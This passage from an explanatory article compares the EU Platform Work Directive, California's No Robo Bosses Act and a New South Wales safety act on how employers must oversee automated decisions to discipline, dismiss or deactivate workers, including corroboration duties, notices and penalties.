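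Workers have more ways to find out than they did in Amsterdam. Platforms must disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and the relative importance of each. Courts can order them to hand over confidential evidence. Workers' representatives take part in an evaluation of the systems' effects at least every two years. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay reasonable fees for an expert to advise the representatives there when it consults them about a new system. Data-protection authorities can fine platforms that break the rules on algorithms up to the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

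Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Because a directive binds governments, a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law gives it effect. In any state that missed the deadline, couriers must rely mainly on the GDPR and existing labour law for now. James Farrar, the ADCU's general secretary, warned in 2023 that the directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments took enforcement seriously.

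### California's duty to corroborate

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026. The act takes effect on 1 July 2027 and, according to the National Law Review, makes California the first US state to require meaningful human oversight of certain employment decisions made with AI.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

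The reviewer may use other evidence, such as personnel files, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. But the act also allows the reviewer to use the same data as the software, and checking that data again will catch little besides mistakes in the program's arithmetic. Suppose a program recommends dismissing a cashier because she was late nine times. If her manager checks the clock records and counts nine late arrivals, he has arguably corroborated the output, but he has not learned that on six of those days her previous shift at another branch had overrun.

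Earlier versions of the bill would have required more. When Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in February 2026, his office's announcement, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, referred to "independent verification". The summer version would have required an independent investigation, according to the California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)*. The duty in the final act omits the word "independent", which is probably the most important thing the bill lost.

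An employer that relied primarily on software for a decision must give the employee a separate written notice when it tells her the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She may then ask for a meaningful description of her own data that the system used. The act gives her no right to learn how the system weighed those data or to have someone reconsider the decision, though the Platform Work Directive offers both.

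These rules apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system. A company could say that the software was only one factor among several and send no notice, so the employee might never learn that there was anything to contest. The act partly guards against this by putting the burden of proof on the employer, which has the records, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber. Once someone bringing a case shows that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

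The act does not help most gig workers. Versions of the bill in May and June 2026 covered the deactivation of accounts as well as discipline and dismissal. The main duties in the final version apply to decisions about "employees", which excludes people who are legally independent contractors. The National Law Review calls this a specific carve-out, though no clause in the act mentions gig workers by name. The word "deactivation" now appears only in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. A driver in Los Angeles whose account is closed would first have to establish that she was an employee, which a driver in Lisbon will not need to do to be protected against automated decisions under the directive, once Portuguese law gives it effect.

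### Cost, scope and private lawsuits

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the hospital association opposed it as part of a coalition. Newsom had vetoed a predecessor, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). That veto gave the bill's supporters reason to accept a narrower version.

Employers have a reasonable point about the staff time that independent investigations take. Suppose a chain of hospitals issues 500 automated warnings a month. Investigating each one independently for two hours would take 1,000 hours, or about six full-time staff, and a half-hour check of the records for each would take 250 hours. Investigating every warning for a late arrival would be excessive. The argument is much weaker for dismissals, which are rarer and do far more harm when they are wrong. The legislature could have required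 independent evidence for dismissals alone.

Unions complain mainly about enforcement. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act against an employer, but the civil penalty is only $500 per violation. If skipping a proper review saves a company $100 each time, the company still saves money overall if it expects to pay the penalty in fewer than one in five cases. Courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping reviews riskier. According to the National Law Review, employees may sue on the state's behalf to collect penalties, but they cannot sue under the act for their own lost wages or emotional distress. The No Robot Bosses Act, a bill in the US Congress with little support, would let workers claim their actual losses or up to $20,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated.

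Employers can object that suits of that kind would punish them for paperwork errors. A company that forgot to send 500 notices could face claims of up to $10 million, even if every dismissal was justified. But the European cases show that workers can lose time and compensation if they must wait for the authorities. The French complaint against Uber took about six years to produce a fine, which goes to the state, and a Swiss group is now preparing a separate claim for drivers' compensation. The drivers who went to court themselves won their appeal within three years of losing their accounts. They could do so because they had support from a union and a specialist organisation, which few dismissed workers have. A right to sue for actual losses, without large fixed sums for a missing notice, would answer much of the employers' objection and still compensate someone who lost her job because nobody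 checked the decision.

Unions and employers can also opt out of the California act through a collective agreement that clearly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. Workers could end up with more or less protection than the act provides, depending on their union's bargaining power.

### Treating the software as a hazard

All these rules barely address systems that harm people even when a human reviews them properly. Suppose the software in the imaginary warehouse recommends a warning for a picker who slowed down on a wet floor. A manager checks the figures, interviews him and confirms that he missed the target. The manager has properly reviewed the recommendation, but the target is still dangerous because it penalises pickers for slowing down when the floor is wet.

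New South Wales, in Australia, took a different approach in 2026 with an act that treats digital work systems as a matter of health and safety. The employer has to deal with the risk that the target creates, much as it would with an unguarded machine, no matter who approved the warning. This suits the picker's problem better than a right to human review, and he doesn't have to lose his job before anyone looks at the software. It would do less for a courier whose account is closed because of a false accusation, since her problem is that the decision was unfair.

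The Platform Work Directive tries to cover both. It requires human decisions and reasons, makes platforms assess the risks their systems pose to workers' physical and mental health, and forbids platforms to use those systems in ways that put workers under undue pressure. But the safety rules protect only people who have an employment relationship with the platform or whom the law treats as having one. A self-employed courier can demand a human decision about her account but cannot use these rules to challenge an app that gives her too little time to cycle safely.
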